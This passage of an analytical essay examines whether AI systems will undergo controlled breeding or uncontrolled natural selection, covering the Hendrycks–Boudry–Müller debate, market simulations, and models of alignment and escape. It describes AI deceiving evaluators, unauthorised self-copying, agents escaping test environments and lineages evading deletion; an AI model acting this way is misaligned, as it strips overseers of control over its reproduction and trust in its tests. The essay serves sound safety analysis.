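With 135 genes at every location, Lenia still had a vast number of untried patterns when the expanding ones took over, so exhaustion doesn't explain Chan's results. A larger space of possibilities doesn't help if one way of living wins everywhere. An ecology in which a common species becomes food for others, or creates places for them to live, might help. This is the strongest argument for conserving matter, but the early Flow-Lenia run suggests that conservation has to come with other ways for species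 to depend on one another.

Neither kind of stall depends on whether selection comes from inside or outside the world. Sims's creatures and the Aquarium lineage evolved under outside selection, and they compare well with what has evolved in worlds without it. The evidence therefore suggests that most worlds need richer organisms and richer ecological interaction more than a different source of fitness.

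Endogenous fitness might still be necessary in worlds where organisms can acquire abilities their designer didn't provide for, because a designer's fitness score could fail to reward those abilities and become the main obstacle to novelty. If organisms can't acquire such abilities, the score may make little difference, because they have nothing more to discover. To test this, researchers would need to take a world that allows new abilities and run it with and without a score, which none of these experiments did.

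## Controlled breeding and uncontrolled natural selection in AI

The designer of an artificial world can stop it at any time, whether or not its organisms have endogenous fitness. Nobody has that power over AI systems as a whole, because many companies, governments and individuals copy and modify them. Some researchers fear that natural selection will act on these systems and favour traits that nobody wants. Others reply that AI systems evolve as dogs and wheat do, with people choosing what to copy.

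### What breeding and natural selection share

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection are variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions don't specify where the variation comes from or why some variants reproduce more. Breeding only the calmest dogs therefore meets all three, as do Avida, novelty search and Picbreeder. The philosopher Robert Brandon, quoted in *The causes of COVID-19*, calls artificial selection "just one type of natural selection".

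The Price equation, a general formula for how a trait changes between generations, also gives the same answer whoever does the selecting:

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w_i,z_i)+\operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the trait of individual *i*, $w_i$ is the number of copies it leaves, and $\Delta z_i$ is the difference in the trait between the individual and its copies. Bars mark averages. Suppose four AI agents have caution scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 exact copies. The last term is zero because the copies are exact, and the covariance is −0.15, so average caution falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The fall is the same whether a customer who dislikes slow answers picks the agents to copy or the cautious agents run out of money for their servers.

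A customer who chooses one AI agent can choose a different one next time. But if agents pay for their own servers and copy themselves, nobody may be able to stop them. Natural selection is uncontrolled when no human can veto differences in reproduction, and Lewontin's conditions do not include this criterion.

### Competition as the selector

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most influential AI systems are likely to be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require intention. A cuckoo, for example, gets other birds to raise its young without planning to.

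Hendrycks supports the claim about natural selection with Lewontin's conditions. Companies and armed forces will adapt AI agents to many different tasks, which supplies variation. New agents will resemble old ones, because developers reuse designs and data even when they train a system from scratch. People will copy the agents that do better, so the agents do not have to copy themselves.

Competition then determines which agents do better. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies copy it. A company that checks all its agent's decisions may likewise lose to one that has stopped checking. A developer who builds a safe agent cannot prevent this, because less careful developers will still build agents that outcompete it. Eventually AI systems develop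 their own successors, and people have little influence over what these successors are like.

### AI as a domesticated species

In their 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich think his argument relies on two meanings of natural selection. They say he uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants survive.

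To separate the two, Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian space, which places evolving populations along several scales, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves and how far success depends on their own features rather than luck. Typical Darwinian populations have plenty of variation, accurate but imperfect copying, and mostly small changes from one generation to the next. Marginal cases include empires, which grow without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves without mutating.

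AI development is also far from the typical case. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so lineages become tangled, and engineers can redesign a system in one large step. Above all, intelligent agents direct both the variation and the selection. Boudry and Friederich consider directed selection more important than directed variation, because even random variation produces different outcomes when someone chooses among the results.

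Some writers compare AI with domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Breeders have often removed aggressive dogs and kept obedient ones, which is the opposite of selecting for selfishness. But people can also breed dogs to fight or select AI systems to kill, so domestication does not guarantee safety. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also describes developers as selecting AI for usefulness, but predicts that this will produce sycophancy. The danger would then come from systems that confirm people's unhealthy beliefs rather than from systems that seek power.

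The objection is right that selfishness does not follow directly from Lewontin's conditions, because they do not determine which traits spread. But it doesn't refute Hendrycks's more specific claim that competition rewards agents with weaker scruples. Whether it does depends on what buyers reward and how well they can judge it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a world where AI lineages that help humans reproduce less as a result. If the benefits to humans are shared across all lineages, helpful ones gain no advantage. People have to reward helpful behaviour specifically, and if they identify it too inaccurately, selection favours lineages that don't help at all.

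### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels gave a new version of the warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Evolvable AI* discusses AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment.

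The ecosystem scenario has endogenous fitness, and its examples include Tierra. But endogenous fitness alone does not remove human control. Nobody assigned fitness scores to Tierra's programs, but its creator, Thomas Ray, could have ended any run.

Müller and colleagues also worry about breeding AI, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They argue that animal and plant breeders selected traits that had no effect on people's ability to control reproduction. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, did not make them better at escaping. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people rely on their own advantage in cognitive ability to stay in control. Müller and colleagues add that AI could be dangerous well before it surpasses humans, since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts. They want humans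 to keep complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess computers for cognitive ability for decades without making them harder to control, and that a desire to dominate has to come from explicit programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example is good evidence that skill alone does not create a wish to escape. It is weaker evidence about the ability to escape, because a chess program can't write code or find another computer to run on, whereas a general AI agent may be able to do both.

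### Many breeders

Boudry first replied to Müller and colleagues in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in Quillette. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes the case at greater length and quotes their objections to the domestication argument.

One objection is that no central breeder controls AI. Anyone can copy and modify a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that define it. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, and Müller and colleagues think this is closer to ecology than to husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication has usually been decentralized too. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a common plan, and their different tastes produced many breeds instead of one.

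Boudry is right that these people are still choosing. But none of them can stop the others, and a developer can't recall a model that strangers have already downloaded. Selection by many independent breeders can therefore be uncontrolled even though a person makes every choice.

Müller and colleagues also point out that later users may undo a company's selection for docility. A platform may favour whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters, and hostile users may favour whatever is best at attacking. Boudry accepts this but blames the people doing the selecting, as one would blame tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes. He argues that calling the resulting AI "selfish" would be like claiming that poodle genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs.

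This dispute is mostly about words, since both sides expect the same harmful products. However, breeders can also spread traits that none of them chose. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with populations of 20 AI agents. All the agents ran the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each task.

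In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same hard arithmetic question. In two simulated markets, agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes had no penalty, but each token (a piece of text) that an agent wrote cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with one whose prompt was reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a control without money, the software replaced two agents at random in each round. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

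| Version | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an average agent initially lost about 209 units a round, so it would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. Prompts that discouraged agents from writing out their steps spread because they saved money, and agents that skip those steps usually get hard sums wrong. The agents could not have planned this, because nobody told them about the payments or gave them any feedback.

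Pilgrim and colleagues liken their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. They controlled reproduction completely, but a buyer who set the token charge only to save money would have ended up with useless answers. The experiment also weakens Boudry's argument from different tastes, because most real users face some cost for tokens and may therefore all push in the same direction. Buyers who check the answers would resist that push, but Pilgrim and colleagues note that in some fields people can't or don't check them.

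### Deception and what breeders can see

Müller and colleagues argue that current models already show some deceptive competence, which makes it harder for breeders to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks the models only appear deceptive. They learned from human writing, so they continue a story about a rogue AI by behaving as the rogue AI would. *Instrumental succession* gives a similar explanation for apparent self-preservation. Boudry adds that companies retrain models that behave this way, so deception should reduce a model's fitness.

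Boudry and Friederich had also argued that deception cannot explain how selfishness begins, since an AI that hides selfish aims must already have them. For natural selection to be responsible, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

This can happen without any selfishness at the start. If breeders remove the deception they detect, variants whose deception they miss have an advantage. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models beliefs that have both a test score and a separate true value. In the model, repeated alignment tests can cause deceptive beliefs to replace the alternatives in the population. Because this result comes from a model, it shows only that breeding could favour deception.

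Better search does not solve the problem of a bad test. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study agents that generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. In their model, a fraction *f* of a lineage takes an action that succeeds with probability *p*, and the rest take the opposite action. The lineage grows fastest when *f* equals *p*. Otherwise, its expected logarithmic growth per generation falls short by

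$$p\log\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

If the action succeeds 80% of the time but the test rewards an even split, the search leads to *f* = 0.5. The shortfall is about 0.19, which typically makes growth per generation about 18% lower than it could be. Lo and Zhao prove that testing more variants only brings the lineage to the wrong target sooner. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, perhaps slowly. In their model, however, a correct outcome is one that makes the lineage grow, and people may want something else.

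Boudry condensed the essay into a letter, which the *Proceedings* published in July with *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They write that deception gives AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. They also argue that breeders will have to judge complex systems by outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, a system that fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing all of 10,000 independent tests.

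Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also judged by outward behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but one dangerous dog can hurt only a few people, while a fault in an AI model is present in every copy. Boudry also argues that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because whether it is copied in future does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that companies select against deception. They can do so only when they notice it, so whether a model is copied would depend partly on whether its deception succeeds.

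### Escape and resistance

Müller and colleagues compare attempts to control evolving AI with antibiotics. Unless a treatment kills all the bacteria, the survivors are the ones best able to resist it. Suppose an AI has a million unauthorised copies, and one in a thousand has a variation that helps it hide. A search deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, leaving 9,990 ordinary copies and 500 hidden ones. The hidden type's share rises from 0.1% to about 5%. If both types then multiply equally fast, a second search raises the share to about 71%. This is why Müller and colleagues call for complete control of reproduction.

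Boudry accepts the analogy for feral AI, meaning AI that reproduces without human supervision, and thinks some AI will probably become feral one day. But Boudry disagrees about the consequences, expecting an arms race that neither side wins permanently, as with computer viruses, which have not caused a catastrophe in decades. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts, and obedient AI systems could help hunt the feral ones.

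The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks. Boudry and Friederich themselves classed most viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they do not mutate. Some viruses do change their own code, but we can learn little about defending against programs that keep adapting from decades of defending against ones that mostly stay the same.

To gauge how near the danger is, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, or copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. An escaped copy starts uncontrolled natural selection only if it keeps reproducing and its descendants inherit differences that affect their success. The experiments make an escape more plausible, but they do not show a population evolving in the wild.

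Müller and colleagues asked in their original paper whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, whereas people have domesticated AI from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

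Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about how to act under uncertainty. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious harm. Boudry replies that this principle doesn't account for what is lost by forgoing a technology, citing the opposition to nuclear power as an example. But he is open to a stricter rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

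### Breeding without a human breeder

The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents modify their own code, is a borderline case. Müller and colleagues see it as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry counts it as breeding, because people wrote the tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. Boudry is right about who controls reproduction, but the agents produce much of the variation and could one day write the tests as well.

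*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models evolution among AI systems that design their own descendants, so that directed design replaces random mutation. Boudry and Friederich had foreseen such a case and saw no reason to expect this kind of evolution to be blinder than human breeding. It could still be uncontrolled, because an AI that chooses its successors with foresight may not let people veto its choices. Neither "breeder" nor "ecosystem" describes this process well, since the breeder is no longer human.

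### Facts and definitions

Both sides agree that blind evolution among AI systems would be dangerous, that controlled breeding is fundamentally different, and that self-replicating agents should not be released. Whether a market with many selectors counts as "breeding" and whether its products are "selfish" depend on how those terms are defined. Experiments could help settle whether selecting for ability makes AI harder to control, whether deceptive variants spread under testing, and whether escaped copies can sustain a population.

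The classification still matters for policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such a ban would allow a company to publish a model that people can copy but that cannot copy itself, whereas central control over all AI reproduction would not.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful but want measurable thresholds for it. They propose assessing five properties:

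- whether the system can start new copies or instances by itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- how it produces variation, for example by rewriting itself or merging models
- what selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at evading controls
- what it can reach, including browsers, cloud computers and robots.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to record each system's lineage and keep the ability to revoke any variant. A system could then move gradually from breeding to uncontrolled selection, and an auditor could see which safeguard was missing. The Darwin Gödel Machine already has inheritance, variation and selection, so an auditor would mainly need to check whether its agents could start copies outside the experiment and whether people could shut those copies down.

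## Which features of open-ended systems weaken human control

People can lose control of an evolving system in two ways. They lose control of reproduction when they can no longer stop a lineage from spreading, and control of direction when they can no longer predict or steer what evolves. Either can happen without the other. A plant breeder who can't predict what a new cross will look like can still burn every seedling, while a gardener who knows exactly what next year's bindweed will look like may still be unable to get rid of it.

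Natural selection is uncontrolled only when people have lost control of reproduction. People keep control of both selection and reproduction in the breeder scenario described by Müller and colleagues, but risk losing both in the ecosystem scenario. Features of open-ended systems differ in which kind of control they weaken.

### What each feature gives up

Agent-driven reproduction weakens a designer's control of reproduction because organisms that copy themselves continue a lineage until somebody finds it and stops it. When the system's software makes the copies, the designer can end a lineage by not copying it. Designers can still keep much of their control over the direction of evolution even when organisms copy themselves, as Avida's designers did by rewarding logical operations. But they lose some of that control too, because methods of copying can evolve, as they did in Tierra.

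People can still control the reproduction of programs that copy themselves, as Ray could by ending any run of Tierra. They can also lose that control when a system does not copy itself, because other people can spread a model whose weights are public.

Ecological interaction weakens a designer's control over the direction of evolution. The designer has to know which other organisms are present to predict which trait will spread, and evolution keeps changing those organisms. The designer can still remove any lineage, but doing so may help or harm others in ways that are hard to foresee.

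Interaction does not always make evolution unpredictable. The three types of male lizard follow a predictable cycle. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a virtual machine. Each new program had to compete with all the earlier ones. Independent runs converged on similar behaviour, so someone who had watched a few could roughly predict the next. The game's fixed aim, to be the last program running, may partly explain this convergence.

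A minimal criterion leaves the designer who runs the test in control of reproduction, with a firmer veto than most scores give. The designer can expect the tested ability to persist, but doesn't steer selection among the individuals that pass, and so has little influence over anything the test doesn't measure.

Without a fixed objective, a designer can't know in advance what will succeed. Novelty search has no such objective, but software still picks every parent and makes every copy. Under endogenous fitness, the designer also has no score to adjust and can steer evolution only by changing the world. In Geb, Channon could not work out what most of the later agents were doing, even though the software made all the copies. A fixed objective doesn't guarantee control over the direction of evolution either. In the simulated market that charged for tokens, selection for profit produced agents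 that got most of their sums wrong.

| Feature | Control of reproduction | Control of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-driven reproduction | Weaker, because copying continues until somebody stops it | Mostly kept if the designer still sets the test |
| Ecological interaction | Kept, but removing a lineage can have side effects | Weaker, because each lineage's success depends on the others |
| Minimal criterion | Kept by whoever runs the test | Kept for what the test measures and given up for the rest |
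| No fixed objective | Kept while software or people choose the parents | Weaker, because no goal indicates what will succeed |
| Endogenous fitness | Kept while the designer can block copying | Weaker, because the designer can steer only by changing the world |

### One company's agents

Suppose a company runs 100 AI agents that repair software. They all use the same language model, but each has its own notes on how to work, which its copies inherit with small changes. Every week, the company's software counts the faults each agent has repaired and replaces the whole population with copies of the ten best. The company can refuse to copy any agent, and it can expect the number of repairs to rise.

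If the ten best agents can start their own copies on the company's servers, good repairers still have an advantage, but the company has to notice and shut down any copy it doesn't want. Selection can also favour traits the company never asked for. If one agent's notes lead it to start twice as many copies as the others, its lineage will spread faster than its repairs alone would justify.

If the company makes the copies again but puts all the agents to work on one shared program, the agents affect one another's counts. An agent that looks only for easy faults does well while the others tackle hard ones, but badly once most of them look for easy faults too. The company can still delete any agent, but it can't assume that this week's best way of working will be the best next week.

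Alternatively, the agents could work separately and reproduce only if they repair at least five faults and pass a security check. The software would choose parents at random from those that qualify. Agents that fail the check couldn't reproduce, which gives the company a strong veto over whatever the check detects. But an agent that repairs 50 faults would have no advantage over one that reliably repairs five, and the notes could drift in any way that didn't affect whether agents qualify.

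The company could also go back to ranking but reward agents for repairing faults in ways no earlier agent had used. It would still make every copy, but it would not know what kinds of repair to expect or whether it would want them.

The company can still end the experiment after any one of these changes, because every copy is on its servers. If the agents instead earn money from customers, rent servers from other firms and start their own copies there, the company may be unable to stop a lineage, and customers' payments determine which lineages grow. Access to outside servers matters most, because the company could still switch off agents that earned money but copied themselves only on its machines.

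### Steering through indirect incentives

Even a designer who chooses every incentive may have trouble steering an open-ended system. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain why in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* by distinguishing between what the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue.

The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including safety, even if nobody has written that down. The explicit incentives are the pressures the designer builds into the search. In ordinary machine learning, these incentives nearly always translate the ideal objective directly, so somebody who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, they are often a guess about what will lead to something good. For example, a researcher who hopes to evolve general intelligence might build a world where organisms only have to survive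 and reproduce. On Earth, those pressures led to human intelligence in one branch of life and to very different results in others.

Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy, who sets rules for companies but doesn't design their products. Indirect control is harder because a small change in the rules can have effects that nobody can predict. They also mention that open-ended search may have regular higher-level patterns that designers could learn to use.

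Agents that can learn also develop incentives of their own. Hunger helped human ancestors survive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. People also use birth control, although evolution's explicit incentive favours reproduction. So even if a designer chooses explicit incentives that match the ideal objective, the agents may pursue something else, especially when their surroundings change.

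Ecoffet and colleagues do not think this second gap is always bad. If people cared only about maximising reproduction, they would give up much of what they value, including justice, love and intellectual life. Human reason evolved because it helped people survive, and people then used it to question their own desires. AI safety research usually tries to keep an AI's goals close to those people specify, but in open-ended search a designer might want agents to go beyond the explicit incentives, because these only roughly approximate the ideal objective. Nothing guarantees that agents which do so will respect people. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that studying how human morality evolved could show which pressures make such respect more likely.

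Ecoffet and colleagues draw their evidence on steering evolution from animals. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and selection made foxes tame in only 30 generations. Other interventions went badly wrong. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. From these cases, Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that people can shape the products of open-ended evolution after the fact, but should be humble about predicting what happens in a complex ecology.

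These examples don't separate the two kinds of control. The fox breeders had a fixed objective and chose which animals could mate. Nobody chose which bees or toads bred once they were living wild, and the animals also met new predators, prey and competitors. The contrast supports keeping control of reproduction, but it can't show how much of the harm came from losing that control and how much from ecological interaction. It is also weak evidence about a sealed system whose designer has given up only the objective.

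Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments that would test control of direction more cleanly. One would run an open-ended system, then split it into several identical copies and measure how far they diverge under different random events. Another would train a controller to choose explicit incentives for a precisely stated ideal objective, then check whether the system produces what the objective requires. A simple benchmark would require novelty search to find as many behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall. The convergence that Kumar and colleagues found is some evidence about predictability, but it comes from a game with one clear way to win.

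### Whether safety has to come before deployment

A more urgent version of this concern comes from Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, later revised as *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*. They argue that unpredictability follows from the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues, because it requires novelty. Suppose that an observer stops watching at time *t*, and let $P_{M_t}(A)$ be the probability that this observer gives to a product *A*. Novelty then implies

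$$\forall t<t'\ \exists t^*>t':\quad \mathbb{E}[P_{M_t}(A_{t'})]>\mathbb{E}[P_{M_t}(A_{t^*})]$$

Whatever the system produces at a later time *t'*, it will eventually produce something that this observer would have found even less likely. If the system makes scientific discoveries, nobody can list them all beforehand and check that none is dangerous.

The argument works for an observer who stops watching. Learnability, the other half of the definition, means that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. An observer who can't predict a product may also still be able to predict whether it will be harmful. POET's designers could not foresee its obstacle courses, but every product was either a course or a simulated walker. The formula therefore shows that a safety check made once at the start will go out of date, but not that monitoring or limits on a system's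 outputs must fail.

Sheth and colleagues also discuss ecological interaction. Even when each agent wants to avoid causing harm, the agents' incentives can push them into a situation where each has to harm others. Testing the agents one at a time would miss this. The history of a system that keeps changing is also hard to reproduce, so it is difficult to tell which event caused a bad result.

They describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public registry of add-on skills grew to over 5,400 entries, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. The case illustrates growth outpacing safety work, but any popular software registry could have the same problem. It doesn't establish that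 the trade-off is unavoidable or that open-endedness caused the problem.

Their proposed remedies include human monitoring, limits on how much successive products may differ, and safety tests that change along with the system. They also suggest building safety constraints into minimal criterion coevolution. In the company's case, this would mean making the security check part of the test for reproduction. The suggestion fits the table above, because a minimal criterion allows a veto while leaving room for novelty. As with any minimal criterion, though, the veto covers only what the test can detect.

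In the revised paper, Sheth and colleagues argue that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a long-running open system, though some researchers expect interacting agents to develop it by themselves. Others see open-ended training as a way to make AI safer. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for example, argues that agents that face an endless variety of challenges cope better with unfamiliar tasks and partners. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but say the same adaptability can produce failures that are harder to predict. They also argue that finding risks early can prevent both serious failures and excessive regulation later, in reply to those who think constraints will either fail or destroy what makes open-ended systems useful.

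Other researchers disagree about the order of the work. Hughes and colleagues argued in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that safety and open-endedness should advance "in tandem", because the right safeguards may depend on how a system works. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) similarly argues that work on capability and safety should proceed together, "not in sequence". It argues that the ability to extend its own standards of evaluation would make an AI both open-ended and hard to constrain.

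The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because researchers can develop safeguards alongside an experimental system and still refuse to deploy it until the safeguards work. Sheth and colleagues say that they do not want to limit creativity broadly until researchers fully understand safety. It is harder to decide when an experiment becomes risky enough to need the same caution as deployment. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) expresses confidence that its self-modifying coding agents were never unsafe, but warns that scaled-up versions could be.

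### Containment

An experiment can drop the designer's fitness score and let organisms copy themselves without letting them affect anything outside it. Tierra has endogenous fitness and agent-driven reproduction, but its programs run only on a simulated computer and are just data on a real one. This kind of containment preserves human control of reproduction but does not restore control over the direction of evolution. Ray could not foresee the parasites that evolved in Tierra, but they could not spread beyond the simulated computer.

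In 1995, Ray proposed spreading Tierra over many computers. *Containment* (Ray, 1995) explains that the programs would move between machines only through simulation software that does not evolve. They could not sense or reach the real network. Ray planned hard limits on how much each program could send, and suggested charging programs for network access if traffic became too heavy, so that they would evolve to use less. Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project.

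Ray compared the arrangement to email, arguing that people are unpredictable and sometimes malicious, but their messages cause no trouble on the network because they are only data. But emails have since spread malicious software and tricked people into sending money, because people and programs act on what they receive. Tierra is easy to isolate partly because nobody needs its programs to affect anything outside it. An AI agent that writes code, makes purchases or gives advice is useful only if its outputs affect the world.

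Ray recognised part of this problem in *Living Together* (1995), which warns that even confined digital organisms may have interests that conflict with human ones and recommends limiting the devices they can use. Ray expected people to breed organisms for useful work and then "neuter" them so they could not replicate. Freely evolving organisms would live in the digital equivalent of an aquarium.

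Ray also thought ordinary machine code was probably too brittle for organisms to evolve in, since almost any mutation would break a program. The later digital soup weakens this reassurance because its self-copying programs evolved in the machine code of a real microprocessor, although the experiment was a simulation. Language models weaken it further because they can rewrite a program deliberately rather than at random.

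Containment can also fail. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports possible investigations after AI agents got out of test environments this year.

### When reproduction no longer depends on people

If people lose control of reproduction, they may still have some control of direction, as long as AI systems still need them. Lo and Zhao examine this possibility in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, published in November 2026. In their model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power, and instances that inherit the same policy form a lineage. The policy is a number *f*, the share of instances that are aligned, meaning that they help people. An aligned instance gives up a fraction *c* of the resources it could otherwise have used to make new copies.

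In each AI generation, meaning one cycle of training and deployment, a shock occurs with probability *p*. It might be a power failure or a fault in the weights that all the instances share, and it hits every instance at once. People then restore each aligned instance with probability *s* and each of the others with probability 1 − *s*. If people offer no other rewards and *s* is above one half, natural selection favours

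$$f^*=\frac{p}{c}-\frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1}-\frac{1-p}{2s-1}\cdot\frac{h_A}{h_H}$$

where $h_H$ measures how well people can restore an instance and $h_A$ how well the lineage can restore its own. A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1.

In this model, helping people slows growth in normal times but is beneficial after a shock. Suppose that shocks occur in 5% of generations and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. If people always recognise aligned instances and lineages can't restore themselves, selection favours a lineage in which half of the instances help. If people are right 95% of the time, the share that help falls to about 45%. If lineages also become about 42% as good as people at restoring instances, the share falls to zero.

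The insurance depends on instances of the same lineage acting independently, so that some help while others don't. If they all acted alike in each generation, selection would usually favour either always helping or never helping. Copies of one AI model may well act alike, in which case the insurance would fail.

While people still decide which instances can reproduce, they can reward alignment more directly. Leaving shocks aside, suppose that people reduce the offspring of any instance they judge unhelpful by a fraction $\pi$. If they never make mistakes, aligned lineages grow faster whenever $\pi$ is greater than *c*. If they misjudge instances with probability $\varepsilon$, alignment beats open unhelpfulness only when

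$$\pi>\frac{c}{1-2\varepsilon+c\varepsilon}$$

If alignment slows a lineage's growth by 10% and evaluations are wrong 10% of the time, the penalty has to exceed about 12% for aligned lineages to outgrow openly unhelpful ones. A 30% penalty leaves aligned lineages with 87% of the growth they would have without penalties or the slowdown from alignment, and openly unhelpful ones with 73%. When evaluation is imperfect, however, very strong penalties can favour AI that only appears to comply or that evades control.

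Once people lose the power to restrict reproduction, the penalty no longer protects alignment. Earlier control affects which policies are common at that moment, but not which ones selection favours afterwards. If people then restore instances without checking whether they helped, alignment only lowers fitness. Suppose that it lowers fitness by 5%, shocks are rare, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. The size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a fully unhelpful one then falls to about $0.95^{50}\approx0.077$ of its starting value. If the two started equal, the aligned lineage would end with about 7% of their combined population.

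The decline can be much slower if people keep favouring aligned instances. In three simulated cases, the aligned share was still at least 87% after one human generation, although in one it was falling towards 20%. People could mistake this slow decline for lasting alignment.

AI's dependence on people also determines the worst outcome in the model, which assumes that unhelpful AI activity reduces human population growth. If AI can grow without human help, its numbers may become too large for the limited supply of human restoration to reward alignment. AI may then outgrow people and drive the human population towards zero. If AI cannot restore itself at all, and human capacity to restore it falls as the human population shrinks, the human population cannot decline to zero, because AI recovers less after each shock and its population shrinks too.

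In intermediate cases, chance can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of shocks from one starting point at which alignment was too low to sustain people in the long run. In 52% of the simulations, alignment reached the necessary level within ten human generations. Early shocks helped by slowing AI growth while the human population and its ability to reward alignment increased.

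Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because most of the quantities are hard to estimate. Their model treats willingness to check AI behaviour as a trait that people inherit. Checking burdens the people who do it, while everyone may share the benefits, so people who check can have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. In practice, a government could tax everyone to pay for inspections, which would spread the cost without waiting for human evolution.
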